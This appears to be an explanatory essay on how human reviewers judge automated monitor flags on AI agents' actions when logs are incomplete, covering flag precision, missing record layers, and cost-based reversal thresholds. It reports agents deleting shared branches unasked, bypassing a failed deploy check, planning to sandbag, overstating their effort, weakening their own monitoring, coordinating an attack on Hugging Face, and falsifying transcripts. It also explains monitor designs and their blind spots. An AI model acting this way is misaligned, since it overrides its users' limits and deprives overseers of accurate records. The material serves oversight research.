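# Human review of automated flags on AI actions when the record is incomplete

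## Monitors, flags and the reviewer's three choices

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending data over networks. A company running thousands of agents cannot have a person watch each step, so it uses a second automated system, called a monitor, to read what the agents do and mark actions that look wrong. The monitor is usually a language model too. Each mark is called a flag, which can apply to one action or a whole session and sometimes includes a score and a written reason. The monitor looks for violations, which are actions that the agent had no authority to take or that break a stated rule.

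Monitors flag some actions they shouldn't and miss others they should flag, so some flags go to a human reviewer, who decides whether the monitor was right. The reviewer can uphold the flag, reverse it or hold the case open. This choice is often harder because the reviewer lacks a full account of what happened, since parts of logs go missing for many reasons.

### What an agent does and what a monitor reads

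An agent works in a loop. The user types a request, and the model responds with a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format, such as one to list the files in a folder. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the tool output, here the list of files. The model reads the output and issues another call, and this continues until it finishes the task or stops without finishing. Many models also write out reasoning between calls. The record is whatever part of this the reviewer can still consult: the instructions, the calls, the outputs, the reasoning, and the state the agent left the files and servers in.

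Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of occasions when its agents overstepped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a server the team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have wanted to delete only local branches.

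Suppose the deletion went through and a monitor flagged it afterwards. The reviewer has the request, the commands and the flag, but not the output of the listing command, which would have shown who owned the deleted branches. If all of them were the user's own abandoned work, the agent did more or less what the user wanted, but if some belonged to colleagues, it destroyed work that the user had no right to delete.

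The missing list matters more under some rules than others. If an agent may delete whatever belongs to the person asking, the decision depends on who owned the branches, so the reviewer needs the list. Anthropic's rule is stricter. Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a loose request to tidy up does not cover a batch deletion. A reviewer applying that rule could uphold the flag without knowing who owned the branches.

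Monitors also differ in how much of a session they read. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier, and they remove tool outputs because an attacker can plant instructions there. When they tried putting both back, the classifier did worse on their test set of overeager actions. But without them, the classifier cannot trace where information came from. For example, if the user never named a particular job, it cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up. In the branch case, a monitor like this would never have read the list of branches, even with the log intact, and the reviewer would need evidence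 that the monitor had not used to raise the flag.

Either way, the hard part is usually deciding whether the user consented. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but had mistakenly treated something the user said earlier as permission. A person reviewing the branch case also has to decide whether the user gave permission, based on four words from the user.

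### Before the action or after it

Some monitors act before the agent's command runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits inside the project folder and harmless operations such as reading files skip the check. A fast yes-or-no filter, set to err towards blocking, checks everything else. Whatever it stops goes to a slower second pass, in which the model reasons before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. The system stops and brings in the human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans. It replaces a prompt to approve each action, which users accepted 93% of the time.

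Other monitors check sessions only after they have ended. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which reports an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor their own staff's coding agents this way. At Anthropic, people review roughly thirty summaries a week. The monitor's score may arrive after colleagues have reviewed the agent's code and merged it into the main code base, so a flag can concern a change that has already taken effect.

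The effect of the reviewer's verdict depends on whether the review happens before or after the action. Before the action, a false flag causes a delay or a retry, and a mistaken approval lets the damage happen. The reviewer has no result to inspect yet but can usually ask the user what they meant. After the action, the branches are gone whatever the reviewer decides. The verdict then determines whether someone restores them, whether the agent keeps its permission to delete, and whether the company logs an incident. There may be more evidence by then, such as a colleague's complaint that a week's work has vanished, but there has also been more time for evidence to disappear.

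### Uphold, reverse or hold open

A reviewer who upholds a flag lets it stand, along with any consequences. A reviewer who reverses it overrules the monitor and treats the action as acceptable. A reviewer who holds the case open postpones the verdict while someone looks for more evidence or the case moves to a person with more access or authority. In the branch case, this might mean asking the user which branches they had in mind, or asking the team whether anyone has lost work.

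| Verdict | If the action was a violation | If it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold | Correct | A false flag stands, and the agent or its user bears the consequence of a breach that never happened |
| Reverse | Wrongful reversal: nobody repairs the damage, and the agent may repeat it | Correct |
| Hold open | The risk continues until somebody decides | Legitimate work waits under suspicion |

A false flag is a flag on an action that was not a violation. The error starts with the monitor, and the reviewer shares it if they uphold the flag. A wrongful reversal is the reviewer's error alone, because the reviewer overturned a correct flag. Violations that the monitor missed never enter the queue, so reviewing flags more carefully cannot catch them.

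Holding open has errors of its own, as the bottom row of the table shows, although it can look like the error-free choice. How much harm those errors do varies greatly with the setting. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the report on an open model for office work, describes an audit of agent runs for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns the reward without accomplishing the task. The model's developers confirm a case only when they can causally link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and where evidence is missing the case "remains unknown for human review." This rule is sensible for an audit of training runs, because the developers can leave a doubtful run out of the data and lose little. But when an agent still has permission to delete branches on a shared server, somebody has to decide what it may do while the case is open, and that decision has much the same effect as a verdict.

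### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI has published the most detailed numbers on such a system, in a March 2026 description of how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor is one of its strongest reasoning models. It covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and its review arrives about 30 minutes after a session, according to Help Net Security. IT Brief UK reported that over five months the system had read tens of millions of trajectories, each a complete run by one agent. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent works towards a hidden goal. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human teams for safety oversight and security incidents. Many of the 1,000 came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad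 behaviour to test the defences.

These are very few alerts. Even if "tens of millions" meant only ten million, people saw at most about one run in 10,000. A monitor that flagged 5% of innocent runs would have produced around half a million flags. So either OpenAI's monitor very rarely flags innocent runs, or the severity levels keep most of its flags from reaching people. The published figures don't show which is true, or how many violations the monitor missed. OpenAI does report that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this is only partly reassuring, because employees are most likely to notice blatant cases.

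The severity level therefore determines much of the response before any reviewer is involved. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two episodes in which internal agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither episode was rated P0, the top level and the only one that pages the security team immediately, and that nothing stopped either run automatically. In the same month METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review over the summer had found flaws in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when The Straits Times published *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

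OpenAI is also moving towards reviewing actions before they happen. In March, IT Brief Australia reported that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks before an agent acts. By October, OpenAI required an automated check called Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures.

### Base rates and flag precision

A reviewer with a flag on the desk wants to know how likely it is to be right. Flag precision is the share of flags that mark real violations, and it depends on three quantities. One is the base rate *b*, the share of all sessions that contain a violation. The others describe the monitor: the share *r* of violations that it catches, and the false-positive rate *f*, the share of innocent sessions that it flags anyway. Then

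precision = *b·r* / (*b·r* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

A false-positive rate of 5% means that the monitor flags 5% of innocent sessions, not that 5% of its flags are false. When nearly all sessions are innocent, this can produce a very large number of false flags.

For the monitor's side of the formula there is a recent measurement. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well language models find misbehaviour in the logs of other models. Their main material was MALT, a collection that METR (2025) had assembled from 10,919 agent runs by 21 models on software and research problems, some of them with labels from human reviewers. They reran METR's original tests with two older models and three newer ones. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, where a model hides what it can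 do. (The sandbagging is somewhat artificial: researchers typically produced it by telling a model to sabotage the task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning.)

The base rate has to be measured in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, a research organisation. In a public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work without permission. In Transluce's own traffic, the figure was 0.0%. For severe overselling, where the agent misrepresents how well the work went, the figures were 1.8% and 0.1%. Here too, a language model did the judging, so these rates also contain some error.

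Put the two together, for 10,000 sessions and a monitor that catches 80% of violations at a 5% false-positive rate:

| Base rate | Violations | Correct flags | False flags | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 425 | 74% |
| 1.9% | 190 | 152 | about 490 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The monitor is the same in each row. Even if it caught every violation, its precision in the bottom row would rise only to about 2%. Most of its flags are false whenever the base rate of violations is below about 6%.

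The top row is included because its base rate is typical of test collections. About 9,200 of the MALT runs are benign or presumed benign, and only some 15% are anything else. A monitor with respectable precision on such a mixture can raise flags that are nearly useless individually on production traffic, where problems are rare. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because at a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for spotting reward hacking, found that good general-purpose models exceed 93% accuracy, but that the four strongest did 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points worse on its two sources of long tool-use transcripts, the kind that working agents produce. The figures in the table may therefore overstate how well a real monitor would perform.

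A correction in the other direction is also possible. METR expects about 6% of the runs it presumed benign to be mislabeled, because nobody checked them by hand. If a test uses those runs, some of the alarms it counts as false will be correct flags on problems that no human had noticed.

A monitor's precision also depends on which agent it watches. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often different models cheat in 25 test scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 10% or more for several others. If those rates held in ordinary work, which is far from certain, about 11% of the flags from the monitor in the table would be correct for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 64% for a model that cheats one time in ten. A reviewer who learned the job on one model's flags would therefore trust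 the other's too much or too little.

The obvious remedy is to lower the false-positive rate, as Anthropic's two-stage design does. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding the second pass cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, on a sample of only 52. At those rates, and with a base rate of 1.9%, precision would be about 80% instead of 24%. This comparison slightly favors Anthropic's design, because its rates are per tool call and the table's are per session. An agent that makes 200 calls in a session, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, has a better than even chance of at least one.

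Hall and Thompson found that the harder they pushed their auditors to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through. They conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible answer where one must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. For example, if a monitor with the rates in the table flags 6.4% of sessions, one can subtract the 5% expected from innocent work and divide by the difference between 80% and 5%. This gives a base rate of about 1.9%, without knowing which flags were right. The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 4%, the same count of flags would imply a base rate above 3%.

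The reviewer must decide about a single deletion, but precision is still the place to start. If the branch case came from a queue in which 24% of flags are correct, the reviewer should put the odds at about three to one against a violation before reading anything. The vague request and the permanent deletion make a violation more likely, perhaps much more likely. Under a rule that depends on ownership, the missing list of branches could have shifted the odds more than either of those facts, toward a violation or away from one.

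## What the record contains and how parts of it go missing

To judge the branch deletion, a reviewer has to find out what the agent did, whether it had permission, and what it was trying to achieve. Different parts of the record bear on each question. A reviewer missing either the list of remote branches or the user's request still knows exactly which command the agent ran, but without the request can't tell whether anybody asked for it. How much a gap matters therefore depends on which part is missing and which question decides the case under the rule.

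### The layers of a record

| Layer | Question it bears on | In the branch case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Did the agent have permission? | The request to "clean up old branches" and any standing rules |
| Tool calls | What did the agent try to do? | The deletion command and the pattern that selected the branches |
| Tool outputs | What did the agent know, and did the command work? | The list of remote branches and the server's reply to the deletion |
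| Reasoning | What did the agent intend? | Any sign that the agent noticed other people's branches in the list |
| Subagent activity | Which agent acted, and who told it to? | A second agent that ran the deletion on the first one's orders |
| Final state | What changed? | The branches still on the server |
| Wider context | Who was affected, and was this normal there? | Who owned the branches, and how the team usually retires old ones |

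Permission is often spread over more than one message, and part of it may be in settings outside the conversation. In Claude Code's auto mode, users can list the code repositories, storage buckets and internal services that the classifier should trust. Anthropic explains that by default it trusts only the repository the user is working in. An upload to a company storage bucket may therefore break the rules on Monday but be allowed on Tuesday, after somebody adds the bucket to the list. If the log keeps the conversation but not the settings in force at the time, the reviewer may judge Monday's upload by Tuesday's rules.

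Tool calls can also be hard to interpret one at a time. If an agent writes commands into a script and then runs the script by name, the second call shows almost nothing about what the commands do. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge what the script does, but a reviewer can do that only if the record still contains the first call.

The output between two calls often matters as much as the calls themselves. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent ran a command to deploy software, the command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. A reviewer who saw only the second call might take it for a shortcut that the team uses every day. The error message shows that the agent was bypassing a safeguard that had just stopped it.

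An agent's reasoning is the most direct evidence of its intent. In one run from MALT, METR's collection of agent transcripts, an agent worked on a puzzle about a hidden formula. In its reasoning, it planned to imitate a weaker model by acting confused, making some errors and eventually submitting an overly simple answer. Without the reasoning, a reviewer would see an agent that struggled and got the answer wrong.

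But recorded reasoning can still be poor evidence. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's admission that it accidentally exposed several models' reasoning to the training process that calculated their rewards. This happened in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. If rewards depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic believes the mistake substantially damaged monitors' ability to catch problems by reading Mythos Preview's reasoning, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

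Subagents make it harder to tell whether an action was permitted. A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts and gives part of the job. In the subagent's log, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so every task looks fully authorised. Suppose the agent in the branch case had told a subagent to delete twelve named branches. A reviewer with only the subagent's log would see it follow a clear order, and would miss the first agent's mistake of turning a vague request into a specific command.

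Anthropic's classifier checks a task when the first agent hands it to a subagent, while the task is still recognisable as the first agent's own choice. When the results come back, the classifier checks the subagent's full history, because instructions planted in something the subagent read could have hijacked it. If the second check raises a flag, the first agent receives the results with a warning attached.

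The final state is a useful check on everything else, because a server can refuse a deletion and an agent can report work it never did. But it shows only one moment, so if a colleague restores the branches before the reviewer looks, the server will show no sign of damage.

The wider context is everything relevant that lies outside the run. Another agent in MALT gave up on a task, reporting that it had made extensive efforts and kept hitting time limits. It had used only 50.2% of its text allowance, and METR knew that other models and people had completed the same task. Those other results would not appear in the agent's own log.

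METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger example. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a random sample of 30 runs, the investigators found 9 agents whose assignments traced back to one coordinating agent. A reviewer given only one of those nine transcripts would struggle to tell where the task came from or what it was for.

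### Activity that nobody logged or kept

The most complete gap occurs when no system records an action, which is different from no monitor reading it. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by thezvi, the company uses two main monitors for its own staff's agents. One reads only what the agent writes, and covers all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, for most internal users. The other also reads the prompts, but only for 25% of the steps in which a coding agent might do something consequential and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use.

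Anthropic excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring but logs most of what it excludes. If a colleague later complains about lost work, someone can usually read the logs to find out what happened.

In one incident at Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents, on a cluster of machines with access to very sensitive resources. Because of some outdated instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. A less disruptive mistake might have gone unnoticed.

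Anthropic said in its report that its monitoring still missed some employees and some use of sensitive clusters. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an update from 31 August, says the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Many other gaps exist because complete logging costs too much. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and looking for compliance risks. Logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would make storage and processing impractically expensive. The paper recommends keeping less detail and monitoring high-stakes uses more closely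 than low-stakes ones such as summarising meeting notes. It cites network security, where companies moved to sampling, for example by logging one in every 1,000 packets of data.

Sampling works well for measuring how common a problem is, but badly for judging a single action. If a company logged one tool call in 1,000, the log would have a 0.1% chance of including the call that deleted the branches. An agent that made 200 calls would have about an 82% chance of having none of its calls in the log. Complete logs of a few risky uses help a reviewer much more than a thin sample of everything, provided that someone guessed correctly which uses were risky.

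Logged evidence can also disappear. A company may delete logs after a fixed period, before the reviewer reaches the case. Sometimes the flagged action itself destroys the evidence. If an agent deletes code branches, for example, the server no longer holds the work that would have shown whether they were abandoned. The reviewer then has to look for copies on colleagues' machines, which is slow and may not recover everything.

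### Eleven months of lost flags

A monitor can also work as designed and raise a flag that reaches nobody. Section 4.5.8.2.2 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the best-documented example. It involves conversations with a model rather than agents running commands, but the same thing could happen with agents.

Anthropic runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. It also pays contractors, hired through outside vendors, to chat with its models and rate their answers. According to the report quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting intended only for internal use was switched on for all traffic from the platforms these contractors used. The setting turned off both the blocking and the logging, so traffic the classifiers marked "was not recorded or propagated to any review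 mechanisms." This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) describes the failure in the same way.

One setting controlled both blocking and logging, which made the failure much harder to notice. If it had turned off only the blocking, flags would have piled up for requests that the system should have stopped, and somebody would probably have asked why. If it had turned off only the logging, the system would still have refused dangerous requests. With both off, anyone who checked these platforms for flags would have found none, whatever the contractors had been doing.

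Anthropic lost the flags but not the conversations, so it repeated the check by having a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

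The result is fairly reassuring, but it depends on a second automated judge. People read only 92 transcripts, about 8% of those the model marked and a tiny share of the total. They could set most of the rest aside because Anthropic knew who had produced each transcript. If that information had also been missing, staff would have had 1,197 alarming conversations and no easy way to tell the testers from anyone with bad intentions. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

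Zvi's commentary mentions a set of security tests in which Claude models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old runs. The transcripts had existed all along, but nobody had looked for the problem.

### Withheld and scattered evidence

Sometimes the evidence exists but the reviewer isn't allowed to see it, for privacy or other reasons. In the bank example, a reviewer might see that an agent requested a client's credit history but not be allowed to read it. The reviewer could then judge whether the agent was allowed to make the request, but not whether it treated the client fairly afterwards. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide in advance what they log, who may read it and how long they keep it.

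Developers are especially secretive about a model's reasoning because they worry that competitors will train their own models on it, so they often show outsiders only part of it or none. Only about 41% of the runs in MALT include reasoning. METR produced all its sandbagging runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because Anthropic let outside users see that model's raw reasoning.

Even invited investigators face limits on what they can publish. METR's team had unredacted transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, and its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some numbers. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. Readers of the public report can't check this because they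 can't compare it with the private version.

The three website attacks by Claude models led to an open dispute over access. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attacks. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, replied that nobody outside the company could test this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. Anthropic did publish the transcript of one incident so that others could build on its analysis. Outsiders can use the transcript to check the company's account of that incident, but they would need much more to test the claim about safeguards, including details of how those safeguards work.

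In other cases nobody refuses access, but no single person has the whole record. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the data on an agent's work is often split between several companies that do not share it. In the branch case, the maker of the coding tool might hold the conversation, while the code-hosting service has a record of who created each branch and the team's chat contains the complaint about lost work. A reviewer with access to only one of these sources would see an incomplete case, and might not realise what the others contained. The shared log format that Srikumar and Nguyen propose would make the records easier to combine, but somebody would still have to hand them over.

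Collecting a complete record can be difficult even inside one company. METR's investigators visited OpenAI three times, for six days in total. They returned the second time partly to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the third time because they had found the data incomplete and OpenAI had offered a fuller set. The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts but still lacked a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A reviewer with only an hour may miss important evidence in a record that size, even though it was kept.

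### Removed by design

Some evidence is missing because the system's designers decided a judge would do better without it. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and the tool outputs from the classifier to protect it from persuasion and planted instructions. Anthropic also removes the descriptions the agent attaches to its tool calls, leaving only the executable part of each.

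Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the outputs. For example, an agent might read a file containing a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and then try to send them. The classifier's input doesn't include the file's contents, but it does include the attempt to send the passwords, which the classifier should block whatever the reason.

Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only tool calls, without user messages. This version let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests. The classifier did worse with the prose and outputs put back, and Anthropic suspects this is because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own account more room to influence the decision.

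Without the outputs, the classifier often can't determine who owns what. In another case from the incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job," meaning a program running on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier receives the request and the deletion command with the job's identifier, but not the list of jobs, so it can't check whether the job was the user's or whether there were other close matches. Anthropic's rules avoid this problem by blocking the deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

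A human reviewer with an intact log may be able to fill this gap easily by opening the list and seeing who owned the job. A reviewer who has only the classifier's input has to guess. But the fuller record also includes the agent's explanations, which could mislead a person just as they could mislead the classifier.

Removing the reasoning also limits which problems a monitor can find. Auto mode's classifier can catch an agent that takes a forbidden action while hiding its intentions, though it would miss one whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning shows they aren't. Anthropic treats monitoring of reasoning as a separate, complementary check for such cases.

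### Altered records

METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident were falsified in places, all on a small scale. Falsification is harder to deal with than an ordinary gap because nothing appears to be missing. The reviewer's best protection is a second source that the agent couldn't change, such as a log kept by another system.

### Experiments that vary what the judge sees

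Two sets of experiments show how much particular layers matter. Both tested AI judges rather than people, who might use the same evidence better or worse.

METR compared monitors that could read an agent's reasoning with monitors that couldn't, using the 2,690 MALT transcripts that people had checked by hand. The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Removing the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, but monitors needed it to detect sandbagging.

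According to METR, cheating has to happen somewhere visible. For example, one agent that was supposed to speed up a training program submitted the original, untrained model under a new name, and the trick is visible in its code. But an agent that deliberately does badly may leave only a wrong answer in its output.

The experiment probably overstates how much reasoning matters for detecting sandbagging in general. METR told the model to underperform and to hide this in its code and outputs, so any evidence was bound to be in the reasoning. A real agent might be clumsier in its output or more guarded in its reasoning, and METR warns that some sandbagging leaves no sign in the transcript. The reward hacking result rests on more natural behaviour, with 103 unprompted examples, though that is a small number.

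METR also rewrote the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mix of languages, as some models' reasoning is in practice. This had relatively little effect on the monitors, so a reviewer who receives a garbled reasoning trace should not assume it is worthless.

These results can help a company that can't afford to store everything decide what to keep. If its main worry is forbidden actions, such as deletions or uploads, it could drop the reasoning, since the tool calls would usually show those actions. It would lose much more by dropping the reasoning if its main worry is that an agent might quietly do bad work.

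*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, November 2026) looked at the value of the action log. In the experiment, an agent had to match a set of fictional orders with their delivery records, enter the quantity delivered for each, and submit a report. It could see a score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. The tools let it cheat in two ways, by taking unfinished orders off the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work.

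Kezendirane built three sample runs that show why a final report can be almost useless as evidence. Each run had six orders and finished with a perfect visible score, although the agent had completed only half the work.

- One agent tried all six orders and made honest mistakes on three of them.
- Another did three orders and marked all six complete.
- A third did three orders and took the other three off the list.

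The third agent's report is literally true because it had completed every order still on the list, while the honest agent's report overstates how much accurate work it had done. A judge who compared only the reports and the results could easily flag the honest agent and clear the one that cheated.

To find out what had happened in each run, Kezendirane replayed the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment. The program then undid the suspected cheating and checked whether the score fell. The judges never saw these results. Kezendirane defined three views for the judges: the task and the final report; the task and report with the complete log of actions and results; and the log with an added summary of what each action changed. The published detection figures cover only the two views that include the log, so the experiment doesn't measure how many cheats a judge would miss with the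 report alone.

The main test used 60 runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B. The agent tried to cheat in 14 runs and failed honestly in 35. The table compares two judges, a Llama model of the same size and Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Under the narrow instructions, only the two known tricks counted as cheating, while under the broad ones, any action that raised the score without real progress counted.

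| Judge and instructions | Log: cheats caught | Log: honest failures flagged | Log and summary: cheats caught | Log and summary: honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, narrow | 10 of 14 | 10 of 35 | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Gemini, narrow | 10 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini, broad | 11 of 14 | 3 of 35 | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

With the same log and the same narrow instructions, the two judges caught the same number of cheats, but the smaller one raised ten times as many false alarms. The summary helped neither judge overall, although it pointed almost directly at the cheating. It made the smaller judge flag more runs, both cheating and honest, and it made Gemini miss more cheats. There were only 14 cheating runs, so a few different verdicts would change these figures considerably.

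The log contained enough evidence to do better. A simple program that searched it for the two known tricks caught all 14 cheats and flagged only one honest failure. This result is close to a best case, since the program used nearly the same definitions that Kezendirane had used to label the runs. But the program needed the sequence of actions, because the agent's earlier actions determine whether an order was finished when the agent took it off the list.

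Even so, the replay established only what the agent did. Kezendirane notes that the labels can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion, so a rule that depends on intent would need other evidence.

Another test used a trick that neither the program nor the instructions mentioned. The agent added and completed orders that nobody had asked for, which raised the share of finished work on its list. Kezendirane scripted 25 such runs and 25 honest ones with the same number of unfinished orders. With the full log and the broad instructions, Gemini had all the evidence it needed and mentioned the extra orders in all 25 of its explanations, but it did not treat them as cheating and flagged none of the runs.

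The smaller judge, using the log without the summary, flagged all 25 cheating runs and none of the honest ones. But every explanation it gave said the agent had removed required orders from the list, which had not happened. A reviewer who checked that explanation against a complete log would find it false and might then reverse a correct flag.

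## When partial evidence justifies reversing a flag

A reviewer rarely has to be certain about what happened. The verdict depends on how probable a violation is, given the surviving evidence, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If reversing a correct flag would do great harm, the reviewer should reverse only when a violation is very improbable. If letting a false flag stand would do more harm than reversing a correct one, reversal can be right even when the flag has an even chance of being correct.

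### The reversal threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the action was a violation, given everything the reviewer has read. Let *U* be the cost of wrongly upholding the flag and *R* the cost of wrongly reversing it. Upholding is a mistake only if the action was innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)·*U*. Reversing is a mistake only if the action was a violation, so its expected cost is *p·R*. Reversing is therefore the cheaper choice when

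*p·R* < (1 − *p*)·*U*

which rearranges to

*p* < *U* / (*U* + *R*)

The right-hand side is the reversal threshold. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly reversing a flag does 20 times as much harm as wrongly upholding it, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Only the ratio matters, so the reviewer can measure harm in money or working days, provided both mistakes are measured in the same unit.

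Elkan (2001) derived this threshold for automated classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and noted that it can be rational to act as if the less probable answer were true. A bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost it far more than annoying a customer. Likewise, a reviewer with a threshold of 4.8% should uphold a flag that has a 10% chance of being correct.

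Elkan also warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points. *U* is the cost of upholding a flag on an innocent action minus the cost of reversing it, and *R* is the cost of reversing a flag on a violation minus the cost of upholding it. Suppose an engineer in the branch case would need one day to rebuild the deleted branches from copies on colleagues' machines. If nobody does this soon, the copies will disappear and the colleagues will spend 21 days redoing their work. Upholding a false flag wastes the engineer's day, so *U* is 1. Reversing a correct flag loses the colleagues 21 days but saves the engineer one, so *R* is 20.

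Forgetting to subtract that day would hardly matter here, but the same mistake can matter a lot when rebuilding takes longer. If rebuilding took ten days, *U* would be 10, *R* would be 11 and the threshold would be about 48%. A reviewer who forgot to subtract the ten days would put *R* at 21, get a threshold of 32% and uphold many flags that they should reverse.

Doctors have used the same rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. *The threshold model revisited* explains that they looked for the probability at which a doctor would be indifferent between the two. Treating the patient corresponds to upholding a flag, and the disease corresponds to a violation.

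The medical research also suggests that people are bad at naming their own thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of when to treat suspected tuberculosis. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, while thresholds calculated from the harms and benefits ranged from 2.7% to 11.9%. A study of 242 health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh found 25% by intuition and 2.0% to 5.9% by calculation. Thresholds calculated from the workers' own estimates of the harms were similar to those from the medical literature, so the gap seems to arise when people combine the harms into a single number.

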